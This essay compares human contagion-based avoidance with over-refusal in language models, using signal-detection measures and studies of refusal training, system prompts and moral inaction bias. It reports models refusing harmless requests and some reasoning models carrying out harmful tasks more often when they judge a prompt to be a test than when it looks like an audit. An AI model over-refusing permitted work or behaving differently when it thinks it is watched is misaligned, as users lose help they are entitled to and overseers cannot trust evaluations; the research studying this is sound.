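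A defender can plausibly reply that evolution shaped a reaction to cues when nobody could be sure what was in a bottle, and that the reaction persists even when someone is sure. But this makes the reluctance a side effect of a good policy, not a good decision in itself. Psychologists also ran the experiment ten years before the theory was named, so the theory explains the result only afterwards, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

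McKay and Efferson argue that error management theory needs to distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. A person can correctly judge that there is a 2% chance of a snake and still jump, without any bias in belief. In their view, the theory's new claim is that people avoid harmful errors because their beliefs depart systematically from the evidence. This claim assumes that there are limits on how accurate human beliefs can be. People who refuse the sterile juice don't fit either description very well. They correctly believe that the juice is safe, so all they gain by refusing it is relief from an unpleasant feeling.

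People who refuse a free sip of juice also lose almost nothing. When $F$ is close to zero, so is the threshold, and even a very slight doubt justifies refusing. Experiments in which people lose almost nothing by refusing are therefore a poor test of whether they are too cautious.

### A low threshold or poor discrimination?

Someone who avoids many harmless things may have a low threshold and avoid things on weak evidence, or may be bad at telling harmful things from harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harm through, whereas getting better at telling the two apart can reduce both kinds of error.

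*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies signal detection to when language models act, gives the standard measures of each:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

$H$ is the share of harmful cases someone avoids, $FA$ is the share of harmless cases they avoid, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. A negative $c$ means a tendency to avoid, and a positive $c$ means a tendency to accept.

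The cue in the worked example has a $d'$ of about 2.6 and a $c$ of exactly zero, so it has no bias towards caution. It still produces 11 false alarms for every correct alarm, because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. You therefore can't tell whether a threshold is low from the proportion of false alarms alone.

To separate the two, researchers need to measure reactions to both harmful and harmless things. Most contagion experiments use only harmless ones, such as sterile juice and clean sweaters, so they record false alarms but not how people react to real hazards. Haselton and Nettle describe a study of people that does show the difference. Men and women agreed closely on how much sexual interest or commitment various dating behaviours conveyed, with correlations above 0.9, so the men could rank the signals well, but they still overestimated women's interest.

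Researchers can do this more easily with models, because the usual tests cover both kinds of request. When López-Ávila and colleagues added the harmless halves of matched pairs to a model's training, refusals of harmless requests fell much more than refusals of harmful ones. By the formulas above, $d'$ rose from about 1.8 to 2.9 and $c$ from −0.5 to 0.3, which means the model became better at telling the requests apart and less inclined to refuse.

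System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message, seem to work differently from training. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same measures to refusals on XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. System prompts shifted the models' thresholds for refusing more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The main effect of telling a model to be careful, or to relax, is therefore probably to exchange one kind of error for another. However, the analysis counts only explicit refusals, so it treats evasive replies as answers.

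Better discrimination can help a great deal even when misses are very harmful. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse considers an animal for which 10% of noises signal danger and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as running away. If its $d'$ is 2, it runs from 91% of harmless noises at the best threshold. Nesse writes that raising $d'$ to 4 helps "only a little", because 65% of its escapes would still be false alarms. But that figure implies that the animal would run from only about 21% of harmless noises, while still reacting to more than 99.9% of the dangerous ones.

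### Disgust as cheap enforcement

Moral rules could justify a low threshold too, if overlooking a violation does much more damage than condemning something harmless. In a 2018 article in *Synthese*, the philosopher Plakias gives a reason to think it might. People learn norms by copying one another, and they copy violations too, so someone who sees others littering becomes more likely to litter. The damage from ignoring one violation therefore includes some of the violations that follow.

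Plakias argues that disgust blocks this copying. People who feel it avoid the behaviour and reject the offender, and onlookers who see a disgusted face learn not to do the same. Plakias calls disgust "a quick, automatic, relatively cheap punishment". On this account, disgust follows the judgment that someone has broken a norm rather than causing it, which fits the evidence that bad smells and bitter drinks do little to make people judge others more harshly.

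Critics of moral disgust object that an emotion designed to err on the side of caution will be an unreliable guide to right and wrong. Plakias replies that disgust is not meant to be evidence of wrongness, so it makes little sense to accuse it of false positives. This does not fully answer the objection, because even if disgust is a punishment rather than evidence, it can still fall on someone who has done nothing wrong.

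Plakias accepts that disgust misfires, but argues that it is fitting when the behaviour violates a norm the disgusted person holds and is likely to spread. Sexual orientation does not spread through social groups, so disgust at homosexuality fails the second condition even in people whose norms condemn it. Penalties also reduce the need for disgust. If a town already fines people who don't recycle, others are less likely to copy them.

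Plakias mainly cites evidence that behaviours such as smoking and divorce spread, and that people make disgusted faces at unfair offers. Neither finding shows that an onlooker's disgust stops others from copying a behaviour. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* offers some support for the idea that disgust helps people enforce norms at little risk to themselves. When people felt more disgust at a violation, they were more motivated to gossip about it, whereas anger went with stronger punishment of every kind. Gossip is usually safer than confrontation for the punisher, but it gives the accused less chance to correct a mistake.

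### When checking is itself an offence

Some moral rules are so strict that even considering an exception counts against a person. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought, and people rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

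People were least outraged when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money (1.51). When he made the same choice after long thought, outrage rose to 3.43. When he had to choose between two dying boys, the effect reversed, and people were less outraged if he took his time (3.18, against 4.37 for a quick decision). So they objected to someone having to think hard about whether a child was worth a million dollars, not to slow decisions in general.

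In the worked example, a second check was worthwhile as long as its downside was small. Here observers punish anyone they see making the check, so Robert may do better to follow a simple rule without looking any further. Their reaction may be reasonable, since long hesitation is some evidence about his values. But fear of that reaction may also keep people from reexamining a bad rule.

Tetlock and colleagues also expected that merely thinking about a forbidden trade would make people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values, a response they call moral cleansing. People who read about the choice between Johnny and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read about the two boys (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against auctions of adoption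 rights after considering a list of forbidden trades than before. Libertarians, who mostly did not object to the auctions, showed no such increase.

This resembles contagion, except that the contaminant is a thought instead of a cockroach. But Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a simpler interpretation, that the stories made a practical problem seem more urgent. Someone who has just read that a shortage of donors makes a child's transplant cost a million dollars has a good reason to support organ donation, whether or not they feel dirty.

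### What false alarms cost other people

Haselton and Nettle suggest that avoiding a healthy person by mistake may do little harm, depending on the relationship. They count only the harm to the person who does the avoiding, which is reasonable when explaining how a bias evolved but not when arguing that the bias is good.

If each false alarm in the worked example also harmed the person avoided, following the cue would have less of an advantage. Avoiding nobody would be better once the combined harm to both people from a false alarm rose above about 9. Misses can also harm third parties, as when an infected visitor passes a disease to a whole family, so counting the harm to everyone could move the threshold in either direction.

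Avoiding too much often harms the same people repeatedly. Haselton and Nettle cite research in which people felt uncomfortable about even five minutes of contact with someone who had AIDS, although they knew that mere contact could not transmit it. They also describe two Canadian studies in which participants saw slides about either germs or accidents. Those who saw the germ slides were more negative about immigration from unfamiliar groups (Nigerians in one study, Mongolians in the other) than from familiar ones, while those who saw the accident slides were not. The slides contained no information about immigrants, so they could have lowered people's threshold for avoiding others but could not have made them better at telling who posed a risk.

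Plakias agrees that disgust has encouraged discrimination and even genocide, and proposes directing it at actions instead of people. It is doubtful that people can do this, because in the experiments on moral taint, a wrongdoer's badness affected how people rated his sweater, his music and his good deeds, all of which are less closely connected to the wrong than he is.

People sometimes refuse to use a cue because doing so would harm innocent people. Tetlock and colleagues found that many liberals accepted using statistics to set premiums until they learned that the statistics were linked to race. They thought it wrong to use the figures against people who were already disadvantaged, though they did not dispute the figures or claim that ignoring them would be more profitable.

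Small losses add up even when nobody in particular suffers. Nesse suggests that bans on parking beside fire hydrants may not be worthwhile, because the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He speculates that towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### Does avoidance fall when it costs more?

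A higher $F$ raises the threshold, so people who follow the rule should avoid harmless things less often when they lose more by avoiding them. Rozin and colleagues came close to testing this in their 2007 paper. Students imagined wearing a laundered sweater for three hours, alone in their rooms. Either a convicted murderer had once worn it for a day, or it was new with the words "convicted murderer" on its label. Some students rated how pleasant this would be, while others said how much they would pay to avoid it.

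Students in another survey answered questions about a holiday condo that a murderer, or a man dying of tuberculosis, had either rented for a week or owned without ever visiting. They said how much they would pay for it if an identical condo were available at the normal price of $350. Potential jurors in Philadelphia later answered the sweater questions. The table gives the share of people who showed no aversion.

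| Object | Asked for a rating | Asked about money |
|---|---|---|
| Sweater a murderer wore (students, two surveys) | 18%, 23% | 52%, 57% |
| Sweater with "convicted murderer" on the label (students, two surveys) | 33%, 30% | 59%, 55% |
| Condo a murderer rented | 31% | 38% |
| Condo a murderer owned | 31% | 48% |
| Condo a man with tuberculosis rented | 25% | 61% |
| Condo a man with tuberculosis owned | 82% | 92% |
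| Sweater a murderer wore (jurors) | 17% | 66% |
| Sweater with "convicted murderer" on the label (jurors) | 24% | 69% |

In all eight comparisons among students, more were indifferent when the question involved money, by an average of 24 points. Five of the eight differences were statistically significant. The gaps among jurors were larger, at 49 and 45 points. The pattern also held when the same 32 students answered both kinds of question about the sweaters, two months apart. In 19 of the 20 cases where only one answer showed indifference, it was the answer about money.

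This fits the prediction, but it is not good evidence that people were weighing costs. Nobody set a price, so a student who mildly disliked the sweater could have offered one cent to avoid it. Rozin and colleagues point out that people can seem irrational if they refuse to pay even a trivial sum to escape something they admit is unpleasant. They think money makes people feel they ought to be rational. The tuberculosis condo supports their explanation, because indifference rose by 36 points even though asking for a discount costs nothing when an identical condo is available.

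Money does not always have this effect. About a third of the jurors still said they would pay something, and Rozin and colleagues cite a study in which people who could explain the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of losses makes a win more likely, still bet as if it were true. The choices about sweaters and condos were also all hypothetical. A better test would charge real money at fixed prices and record how many people still avoid the sweater at ten cents, one dollar and ten dollars.

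The students also treated disease and evil differently. For the man with tuberculosis, 82% were indifferent to a condo he had owned but never visited, compared with 25% for one he had stayed in. For the murderer, 31% were indifferent in both cases. The groups had only about 35 people each, but the result agrees with Stavrova and colleagues' finding that people apply the contact rule to illness and not to evil. Because students could tell a risky condo from a safe one when the danger was tuberculosis, a general inability to make that distinction does not explain their reaction to the murderer's condo.

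Avoidance can also do non-financial harm, such as offending a friend. Across three studies of 1,694 Americans, Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2020, *Behavioral Immune Trade-Offs*) found that people were less averse to acts that risk infection with friends than with foes, and with honest strangers than with dishonest ones. *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies* reports that people across the societies studied were more willing to take such risks with those they valued. The threshold rule predicts this if avoiding a valued person does more harm. But people may also accept the contact because they expect a friend or an honest stranger to mention being ill, and so think the risk is lower.

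## Do people and models over-avoid for the same reason?

No published study seems to have given people and language models the same contagion test, though some have compared the two in other ways. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, and *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and models distinguish emotions, including disgust. Anyone comparing contagion beliefs with over-refusal has to compare people's reactions to juice and sweaters with models' responses to prompts, which researchers studied using different methods.

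| Property | People | Language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance and names | Avoid sugar from a bottle labelled as cyanide | Refuse safe questions that share words with harmful ones | Shared |
| Mere contact | Reject juice that a sterile cockroach has touched | Refuse more after one unrelated alarming word, but may misread it as part of the request | Shared, perhaps for different reasons |
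| Quantity | React to a trace almost as strongly as to a large amount | Refuse more as harmful passages accumulate | Probably different |
| Permanence | Stay reluctant after washing or a long delay | Recover most of their helpfulness once the user explains | Different |
| Negation | Hesitate over food labelled "not poison" | No direct test | Untested |
| Bad outweighs good | Value an evil person's sweater less, but not a good person's more | One inconclusive test with lucky and extremist numbers | Untested |
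| Contact matters for germs but not for evil | Devalue a coat that an evil artist only designed | No test | Untested |
| Avoidance despite knowledge | Admit that the juice is harmless | Often represent refused requests much like harmless ones | Disputed |
| Audience | Hide a Nazi armband more often when others can see | Refuse harmful tasks more when a prompt looks like an audit | Partly tested |

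### Names, contact and quantity

Of the possible shared reasons, resemblance has the best support. Kim and Kim identified which words in a question a model relied on by measuring how much removing a word changed the model's certainty about how to begin its reply. They sorted the results by hand for 79 of XSTest's safe questions. A model trained with stock apologies relied on an alarming word in 61% of them and on a meaningless one in 30%. A model trained only on reasons for refusing relied on meaningful words in 99%. Sorting the words takes some judgment, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

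All of this evidence is about words, but in people the law of similarity also covers shapes and pictures, as in the fudge and darts experiments. So people and models mainly share the reaction to names.

The parallel is looser for contact. A person can see the cockroach and the juice as separate things, but a model has to work out from the text where a request ends and a stray word begins. Training may be a better counterpart to "once in contact, always in contact". When Kim and Kim attached a stock apology to about 51 training examples containing "shoot", harmless questions with that word received fewer answers afterwards, even though no harmful requests were involved. Such a link weakens considerably when researchers add harmless examples to the training, unlike the badness people perceive in a murderer's sweater.

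Quantity looks like a real difference, because Llama refused more harmless questions as the harmful passages beside them piled up. But a model's sensitivity to quantity can depend on how researchers ask. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, and fitted the ratings with curves of the form

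$$\text{rating} = \beta \times \text{amount}^{\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 1, a sum 60 times as large gets a rating 60 times as strong. If $\rho$ is close to 0, every sum gets nearly the same rating. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 had a $\rho$ of about 0.16 to 0.20 when they rated each sum in a separate prompt, so their rating for £12 was only about twice as strong as for 20 pence. When they rated all the sums together in one list, $\rho$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the rating for £12 was 35 to 55 times as strong.

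These ratings concerned money rather than contamination, and none involved a refusal. Still, a model might look insensitive to dose when it judges one contaminated object at a time, yet grade a list of them sensibly. People rating the chain of 12 pencils can compare them, but their ratings are still well above zero at the last pencil.

### Saying that something is harmless

Nobody seems to have tested negated wording on models directly, for example by comparing refusals of a request that mentions a bomb with refusals of one that says "this is not about a bomb". The word "legally" did little to prevent refusals of the rewritten filing-cabinet requests, but those models had just gone through heavy training on refusals.

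An experiment on a different topic shows that a reassuring frame can lower or raise refusals. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran a classic study in which people divide points between two groups formed on a trivial basis and tend to favour their own. Bose tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which often refused to divide the points at all. When the groups were obviously invented and membership was decided by coin flip, telling the model that this was a psychology study cut refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. When the groups were named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, as in the original study, the same information raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8%.

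Bose suggests that in the invented case the label made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. That doesn't explain why the label had the opposite effect for the painters, and the results come from one model. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that telling a model "this is only a test" reduces its avoidance any more than telling a person "this is only sugar" does.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* contains a hint of something like the neglect of negatives. The researchers wrote each system prompt in a vague version, an explicit one, and an explicit one that also told the model what to do when unsure. The more detailed the instructions, the more the 13 models tended to refuse, even though some of the detailed versions told them not to over-refuse. A possible simpler explanation is that many of the detailed versions also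 included instructions on when to refuse, and a model that follows those instructions will refuse more.

### The case for a common strategy

The best argument that people and models over-avoid for the same reason starts from the idea that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. If the threshold for avoidance should therefore be low, an easily detected cue, such as an insect or an alarming word, is enough to meet it.

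This would also explain why reassurance so often fails. A quick response to a cue can happen before slower knowledge affects it, so the knowledge can be present and make no difference. Boyer describes people as having a threat-detection system that can't use the fact that they wrote the label themselves. Something similar may happen in models. Researchers have found that the signals for harm and refusal are largely separate, and that refusal draws on only a narrow part of what some models represent about right and wrong.

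The argument explains the direction of the errors, their dependence on cues, and their persistence despite contrary knowledge. But it applies equally well to a smoke detector. Anything that has to detect rare dangers will produce false alarms if its threshold is low, so we learn little about how people or models work from the fact that both do this.

The argument also holds only if there is a danger for the cue to detect. Cockroaches carry disease, and requests containing "kill" are sometimes about killing. But a murderer's laundered sweater doesn't physically harm the next person to wear it. A defender has to claim either that people's reaction to germs carries over to the sweater or that the danger is to the wearer's reputation, and either claim needs its own evidence.

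### Shortcuts without a motive

A program can learn to avoid harmless things even when doing so protects no one. This is an example of what machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning, in which a model solves its training task using a surface pattern that happens to work in the training data.

Kim and Kim place over-refusal in this tradition. They cite a 2018 study in which Suchin Gururangan and colleagues examined a task where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Programs could rely on shallow cues, such as shared words or negation, without doing the reasoning the task was supposed to test. If the people who write the contradictions tend to add "not", the word predicts a contradiction, and a program will learn that pattern. Robert Geirhos and colleagues wrote about shortcuts in neural networks more generally in 2020.

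Programs that detect abusive language often treat the names of identity groups as signs of abuse because their training data is skewed, as Al Hasan and Biswas explain. The same error appears in language models' refusals. When someone wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 declined to give a reply that "may be perceived as discriminatory". Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of the whole collection.

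This taint is strange because it falls on the people whom the abuse targets. Shortcut learning explains it easily. A defender of the cost argument could answer that hateful replies about minorities do a developer great damage, so a low threshold for refusing would also produce extra caution around these names. The refusal rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Other results are harder for the cost argument to explain, because they involve errors that do nothing to avoid harm. Kim and Kim found that opening every refusal with "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as an apology, and heavily trained versions of Llama refused school maths problems.

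Shortcuts do not explain why the errors lean towards refusing. A model that relies on alarming words will refuse some harmless requests that contain them, but it will also answer harmful requests that don't. To explain the lean, we have to look at the mix of training examples and the weight given to each kind, such as the $\alpha$ that balances refusals against helpful answers in Xue and colleagues' training.

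People also learn patterns from experience, so shortcut learning might cause over-avoidance in both people and models. Ingram similarly proposed that conditioning makes people avoid a cup marked "vomit". As they grow up, most children stop rejecting juice that a bug has only been near, much as a model learns a narrower rule from better examples. This offers a little support for the idea, but the children may stop because they come to understand how germs spread, which is not shortcut learning.

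### Poor discrimination or a low threshold?

Better training should raise $d'$, the measure of discrimination, if models over-refuse because they are bad at telling which requests are harmful, and $c$, the measure of willingness to accept, if they over-refuse out of caution. Four studies include enough data for a rough calculation of both, in which a harmful request counts as refused if the model did not comply with it.

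| Study | $d'$ before and after | $c$ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues (examples made from refusal triggers) | −0.9 → 1.2 | −2.6 → −0.8 |
| Lu and colleagues (separating lookalikes first) | 1.2 → 2.1 | −1.0 → −0.5 |
| López-Ávila and colleagues (harmless halves of pairs) | 1.8 → 2.9 | −0.5 → 0.3 |
| Kim and Kim (no stock apology) | 1.8 → 2.1 | −1.2 → −0.5 |

Both numbers rose every time, so these models had been bad at telling lookalikes from harmful requests and had also been refusing on too little evidence. Xue and colleagues' model began with a negative $d'$ because it refused 99.9% of the harmless prompts and only 98.6% of the harmful ones, but with rates so close to 100%, the exact figure means little. The tests differ between studies, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

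Kim and Kim's result is the best evidence on whether anyone chose the threshold, because they removed only the apology and kept the training requests the same. Most of the improvement on the benchmark used in the table was a change in $c$. On their other benchmark of harmful requests, $d'$ also rose, to about 2.6. The low threshold came largely from the phrasing of the refusals, and no developer would set a policy on false alarms that way.

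Models that companies release look different. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, $d'$ ranged from about 1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a large open model, to 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average $c$ was positive under every type of system prompt, so the models leaned towards not refusing. The researchers tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests, so those models' scores are rough. Counting only explicit refusals also raises $c$.

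Differences in $d'$ matter in practice. Among the open models that received all 850 requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a $d'$ of 1.79 and Gemma 4 31B had 3.02. If both had a $c$ of 0.43, about the average, Llama would refuse 68% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones, while Gemma would refuse 86% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones.

System prompts changed $d'$ much less, with averages between 2.25 and 2.46 across prompt types. The average $c$ was 0.30 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. A developer who wants a model to recognize danger better therefore has to improve its training or build a better model.

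### Who is being cautious?

The training formula has no term for harm, so if anyone weighs how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, it is probably the people who choose the examples, rate the replies and decide what to release.

They do have reason to fear misses more, because outsiders often count only those. ADL's *The Safety Divide* is an example. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models and two closed ones on ten prompts about subjects such as Holocaust denial, ghost guns and the addresses of synagogues. It combined the results in a "guardrail score":

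$$\text{score} = W_R R + (1 - W_R - W_E)(1 - H) + W_E(1 - E)$$

$R$ is the share of replies that are refusals, $H$ the share with harmful content, and $E$ the share that evade the rules, for instance by adding "for educational purposes only" and then giving the information. $W_R$ and $W_E$ are weights. A model that refuses everything has $R = 1$ and $H = E = 0$, so the weights cancel and it gets a perfect score of 1.

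The smaller version of gpt-oss came close to that, scoring .99, partly by refusing nearly every prompt. The ADL acknowledges that this inflated the score and says that a safe model also engages with users and redirects them. But none of the ten prompts tested for needless refusals, so a false alarm didn't lower a model's score. That makes $F = 0$ in the threshold formula, and the best policy is then to refuse whenever there is any chance of harm.

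GPT-5 scored .75, well below the older GPT-4o at .94. It refused less often (69% against 82%) and gave more replies that counted as harmful (26% against 0%). The ADL thinks one reason may be that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers, which it calls "safe completions", where GPT-4o would have refused. The scoring method may have added to the gap. The ADL's software looked for harmful content partly by scanning for words such as "kill", "racist" and "discriminate", so it risked flagging a reply that explained why a stereotype is racist, the same mistake an over-refusing model makes. The ADL also used human review, but it accepts that some replies may be in the wrong category.

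Developers are also under pressure to avoid needless refusals. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) point out that refusals can affect which model people choose, and they study this using votes from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same prompt. Developers also report over-refusal rates in their system cards, which suggests that they care about needless refusals.

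The balance probably varies by topic. On everyday subjects, where the leading models now rarely over-refuse, annoyed users are the more likely problem. On biology and computer security, one serious miss could do a company enormous damage, and Anthropic has said that its classifiers there block some harmless uses out of caution. Anthropic chose that threshold deliberately, unlike the accidental ones in the small retrained models.

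### Refusals as signals

Over-refusal may have something in common with the reputation account of moral taint if developers worry about how refusals and failures look to outsiders. People who hid a Nazi armband mostly worried about seeming to support the Nazis. A company might likewise want its model to avoid a subject because even a harmless answer could look bad in a screenshot.

The language of refusals gives this some support. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed how chatbots refuse "unsafe" requests. They usually apologise first, but then tend to raise the moral stakes by presenting certain values as "important" and certain behaviour as "not appropriate", so the user gets a moral lesson along with the refusal. This resembles loudly disapproving of the armband when declining to wear it would have been enough.

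Some refusals, though, are a poor way to display values because they don't name any. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) catalogues the barest ones, including 144 in which GPT-4o said little more than that it was sorry and couldn't help. Of these, 72% had identical wording. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons.

Even a moralizing refusal is weak evidence of a motive. The model learned its phrases from examples and from raters' preferences, and the people who wrote the examples may just have thought a refusal should come with an explanation. Naming the particular danger also seems to help in training, even if it sounds preachy to the user. Kim and Kim's models made fewer false refusals when the reasons named the act in question.

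Changing who is watching would give better evidence. Bose cites research by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply, refused more when they took a prompt for an audit. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized the prompt as unreal. This is a kind of audience effect, but it could be the reverse of the one in the armband study. A model that complies with a harmful request because it thinks nothing real is at stake may be judging the danger correctly, whereas the armband students knew the danger was the same in both conditions.

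### A lean towards doing nothing

Cheung and colleagues found that some models are especially cautious even in questions without alarming words, so such words can't be the only cause of their caution. They gave 22 dilemmas to four models, all released by 2024, and to 285 Americans. In 13 dilemmas, the choice was between following a moral rule and doing what had better results, and the models recommended inaction more often than people did. In the other nine, the choice was between self-interest and the common good, and the models were more altruistic than people.

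404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a set of results that shows both tendencies. When helping others required doing something, such as quitting a job, the models chose to help about half the time, as people did. When helping others meant leaving things as they were, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, while people still did so about half the time.

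Models also leaned towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues took everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about each in two ways, for example whether it would be wrong to do something and whether it would be wrong not to. The gap between people's "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

These biases seem to come from chatbot training, which makes them relevant to over-refusal. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the last experiment, which compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments.

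Recommending inaction still differs from refusing, because a model that advises someone to stay in a meeting has answered the question in full. The size of the bias toward inaction also depends on the model. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures it with 218 pairs of questions. In the first question of one pair, a friend will shoot an injured deer if you ask. In the second, the friend will shoot it unless you stop them. Answering "no" to both means preferring to do nothing whether or not the deer dies.

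| Model | Chose inaction both times | Chose action both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

In all three families with two sizes, the larger model had less of the bias, and Gemini leaned the other way. Lee and colleagues also kept only the scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the bias is stronger on these. It averaged about 30% across the eight models, compared with 17% on a random sample of all available scenarios. So chatbot training can produce a general lean towards "no" or towards doing nothing, but it does not have to.

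Cheung and colleagues' last experiment also counts against the idea that models simply inherit human habits from their training text. People prefer inaction too, but the untuned model, trained on the same text, did not show the bias. Other habits may well be inherited. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o showed a stronger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces, and notes that models tend to exaggerate human biases. Marks and Vollberg found that an untuned Llama model already rated small sums of money almost as intensely as large ones. Nobody knows whether models inherit contagion beliefs in this way. A model trained on many stories about cursed objects and murder houses might treat Hitler's sweater as repellent even before any safety training.

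### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could follow Cheung and colleagues' method, giving the same materials to people and to models with and without chatbot training. They could ask both people and models to value a sweater, a coat or a pencil, showing the items one at a time to some and in a list to others, since that choice changed the ratings of money so much. If a model already devalued the murderer's sweater before chatbot training, it would have learned this from human writing, but if only the trained version did so, the training would be the cause.

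The cyanide test needs more adapting, because a model can't drink. A model that works with files could make two identical copies of a cake recipe and choose which to name "malware" and which to name "recipe", just as people in the second sugar test chose their own labels. It would then summarize both. If the model were reluctant to open the file it had named "malware", the cause could not be misreading or suspicion of the experimenter. Naming the files "not malware" and "not recipe" would test whether it neglects negatives. Some conditions should also give a good reason for the odd name, because Boyer's account predicts that an explanation won't reduce people's avoidance, and nobody has tested this on people or models.

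The armband study separated touching an object from displaying it, and prompts can be designed to do the same. A model could be given a museum's canteen menu with a Nazi letterhead and asked either to transcribe the whole page or only to count the dishes, which would keep the letterhead out of the reply. Half of the prompts for each task would describe the result as meant for a public website, and the other half as meant for one archivist. If refusals depend on contact with the letterhead, the model should refuse about equally often in all four versions. If they depend on how the reply would look to others, it should refuse most often when asked to transcribe the page for the website. Volunteers could do the same tasks on paper, so this is one of the few designs that would suit both people and models without much change.

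To test shortcut learning, researchers could repeat Kim and Kim's keyword experiment with a word that has no link to danger, such as "teapot". If the model learns to respond to "teapot" with stock apologies as easily as it does to "kill", then a word's connection with real harm makes no difference. If "kill" spreads refusals further, the model is also using something it already knew about danger, which is closer to the easily checked cue in the cost argument. A separate experiment could keep the same examples and change only the penalty for refusing a harmless request. On the cost argument, a higher penalty should raise $c$ and leave $d'$ roughly unchanged, just as real prices should make people accept the sweater without changing what they believe about it.

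These tests need to be disguised, because models have been trained on descriptions of the originals. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everybody before them has. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't say what the task was. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct length and then giving the group's answer anyway. The figure fell to 39.2% when Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. A model that recognizes the cyanide bottles could similarly reproduce the published result, so the materials should be unfamiliar and the prompt should not mention psychology.

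Researchers would also have to count refusals to take part as results. In the points experiment, Bose's software at first classified the refusals as unreadable output because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.
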